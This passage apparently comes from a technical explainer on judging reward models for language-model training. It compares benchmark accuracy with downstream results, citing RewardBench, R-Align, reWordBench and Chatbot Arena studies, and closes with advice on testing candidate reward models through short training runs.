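| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. Its human solutions average 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can often pick the correct solution by its style. However, one of the tests that best predicted divergence was worse at predicting PPO results than another design, with an r² of 0.74 against 0.83. The study also covers only mathematics, where correctness is clear.

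A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A language model kept improving when trained with the first, but its average test results collapsed when it was trained with the second. The second reward model's explanations for its correct choices were unsound 37 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for the first. Two reward models are too few to prove the cause, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the reward models' explanations against them, which favours models that reason as it does.

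An ordinary reward model doesn't explain its scores, but a developer can reword or reformat a response without changing its meaning and check whether the score changes. In *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), reward models trained to withstand such changes led to better responses than a standard one in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

Most of these experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement. Frick and colleagues instead had people compare the trained language models on the public website Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in these comparisons. In grading, Pair2Score found almost no correlation between pairwise accuracy and final QWK.

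A developer can reasonably choose a reward model for best-of-n sampling by its benchmark accuracy, but for reinforcement learning, accuracy is useful mainly for excluding weak candidates. The developer should next use the remaining candidates to score several responses per prompt from the language model that will be trained, and check both the order and the variance of the scores. A short training run with each remaining candidate, judged by people or by a model that played no part in training, is more informative than another benchmark. The scores also need checking again during training because, as *EvoRS* (2026) points out, accuracy on a fixed test set does not guarantee useful scores once the language model's responses have changed. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to the developer's own base model and prompts, instead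 of using the published model.
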